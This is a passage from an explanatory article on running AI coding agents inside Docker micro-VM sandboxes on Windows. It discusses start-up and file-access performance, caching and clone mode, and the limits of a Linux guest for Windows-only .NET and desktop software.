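Docker says the first run takes longer because `sbx` has to download the agent's image, and later runs start in seconds. Docker's *Comparing Different Approaches to Sandboxing* (2026) likewise gives "seconds" for a Docker micro-VM, compared with 30 to 60 seconds for an ordinary Linux virtual machine on a Mac. Neither gives an exact time for Windows. A developer can measure a restart after stopping the sandbox:

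```powershell
Measure-Command { sbx start app-agent }
```

File access speed may matter more than start time, since an agent can read thousands of files in a session. Lock found that the loss of performance could be "crippling" even on simple projects, which was a deal-breaker for him in many cases. He didn't publish timings or identify the cause, and he thought the problem had appeared only in the previous few weeks.

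Docker says `git status` and directory scans can be noticeably slow in large, directly mounted repositories. It now caches file reads by default on every operating system, which should help, but in its troubleshooting guide it tells users to turn caching off if Git's index becomes corrupted or files have unexpected contents. Lock's complaint predates some of these changes, so developers should try their own repositories before deciding. Clone mode is likely to be faster for large projects because the agent works on the guest's own disk.

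*The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* reports the most precise published timing, for a website built with Docker on an Apple computer. The build took 1 minute 45 seconds outside the sandbox and 1 minute 29 seconds inside it. This is weak evidence that virtualization doesn't slow builds, because Docker on a Mac already runs them in a Linux virtual machine. The test also doesn't show how quickly an agent can search a shared folder on Windows.

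### Windows software in a Linux guest

The main limit for Windows developers is that the guest runs Linux. An agent can edit any program's source code there, but it can't natively build or test software that needs Visual Studio, Windows-only frameworks or a Windows desktop.

Lock's own project, NetEscapades.EnumGenerators, is a good fit because it is a .NET library. Modern .NET runs on Linux as well as Windows, so an agent can compile such a library and run most of its tests in the guest. If the image lacks the .NET tools, the agent can install them once, and they remain until the developer deletes the sandbox.

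A Linux virtual machine is a poor fit for payroll software built with Windows Presentation Foundation, a Microsoft framework for desktop programs. Suppose the software uses the older .NET Framework, and its developers build it in Visual Studio and distribute it with a Windows installer. The agent could change the code for a payslip window but couldn't open the window to check the layout or try the installer. If a developer builds and tests each change on the host, the agent's code runs there with the developer's permissions, and the virtual machine no longer protects the host from it.

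That project needs a Windows guest, such as a Hyper-V-isolated container for command-line builds or Windows Sandbox for checking the window. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a similar choice by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Its system for training agents uses containers for most programming tasks but full virtual machines, despite their higher overhead, for work that depends on a particular operating system.

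Even a project that supports both Linux and Windows can have problems on Windows after an agent works on it in the sandbox. Some npm packages include compiled programs, so if an agent installs them in a directly mounted project, the `node_modules` folder will contain Linux versions that may not run on Windows. Clone mode keeps the Linux and Windows packages separate. Code that passes its tests in the guest can also fail on Windows because the two systems handle file paths and capitalization differently, so the developer still needs to run the tests on Windows before releasing it.
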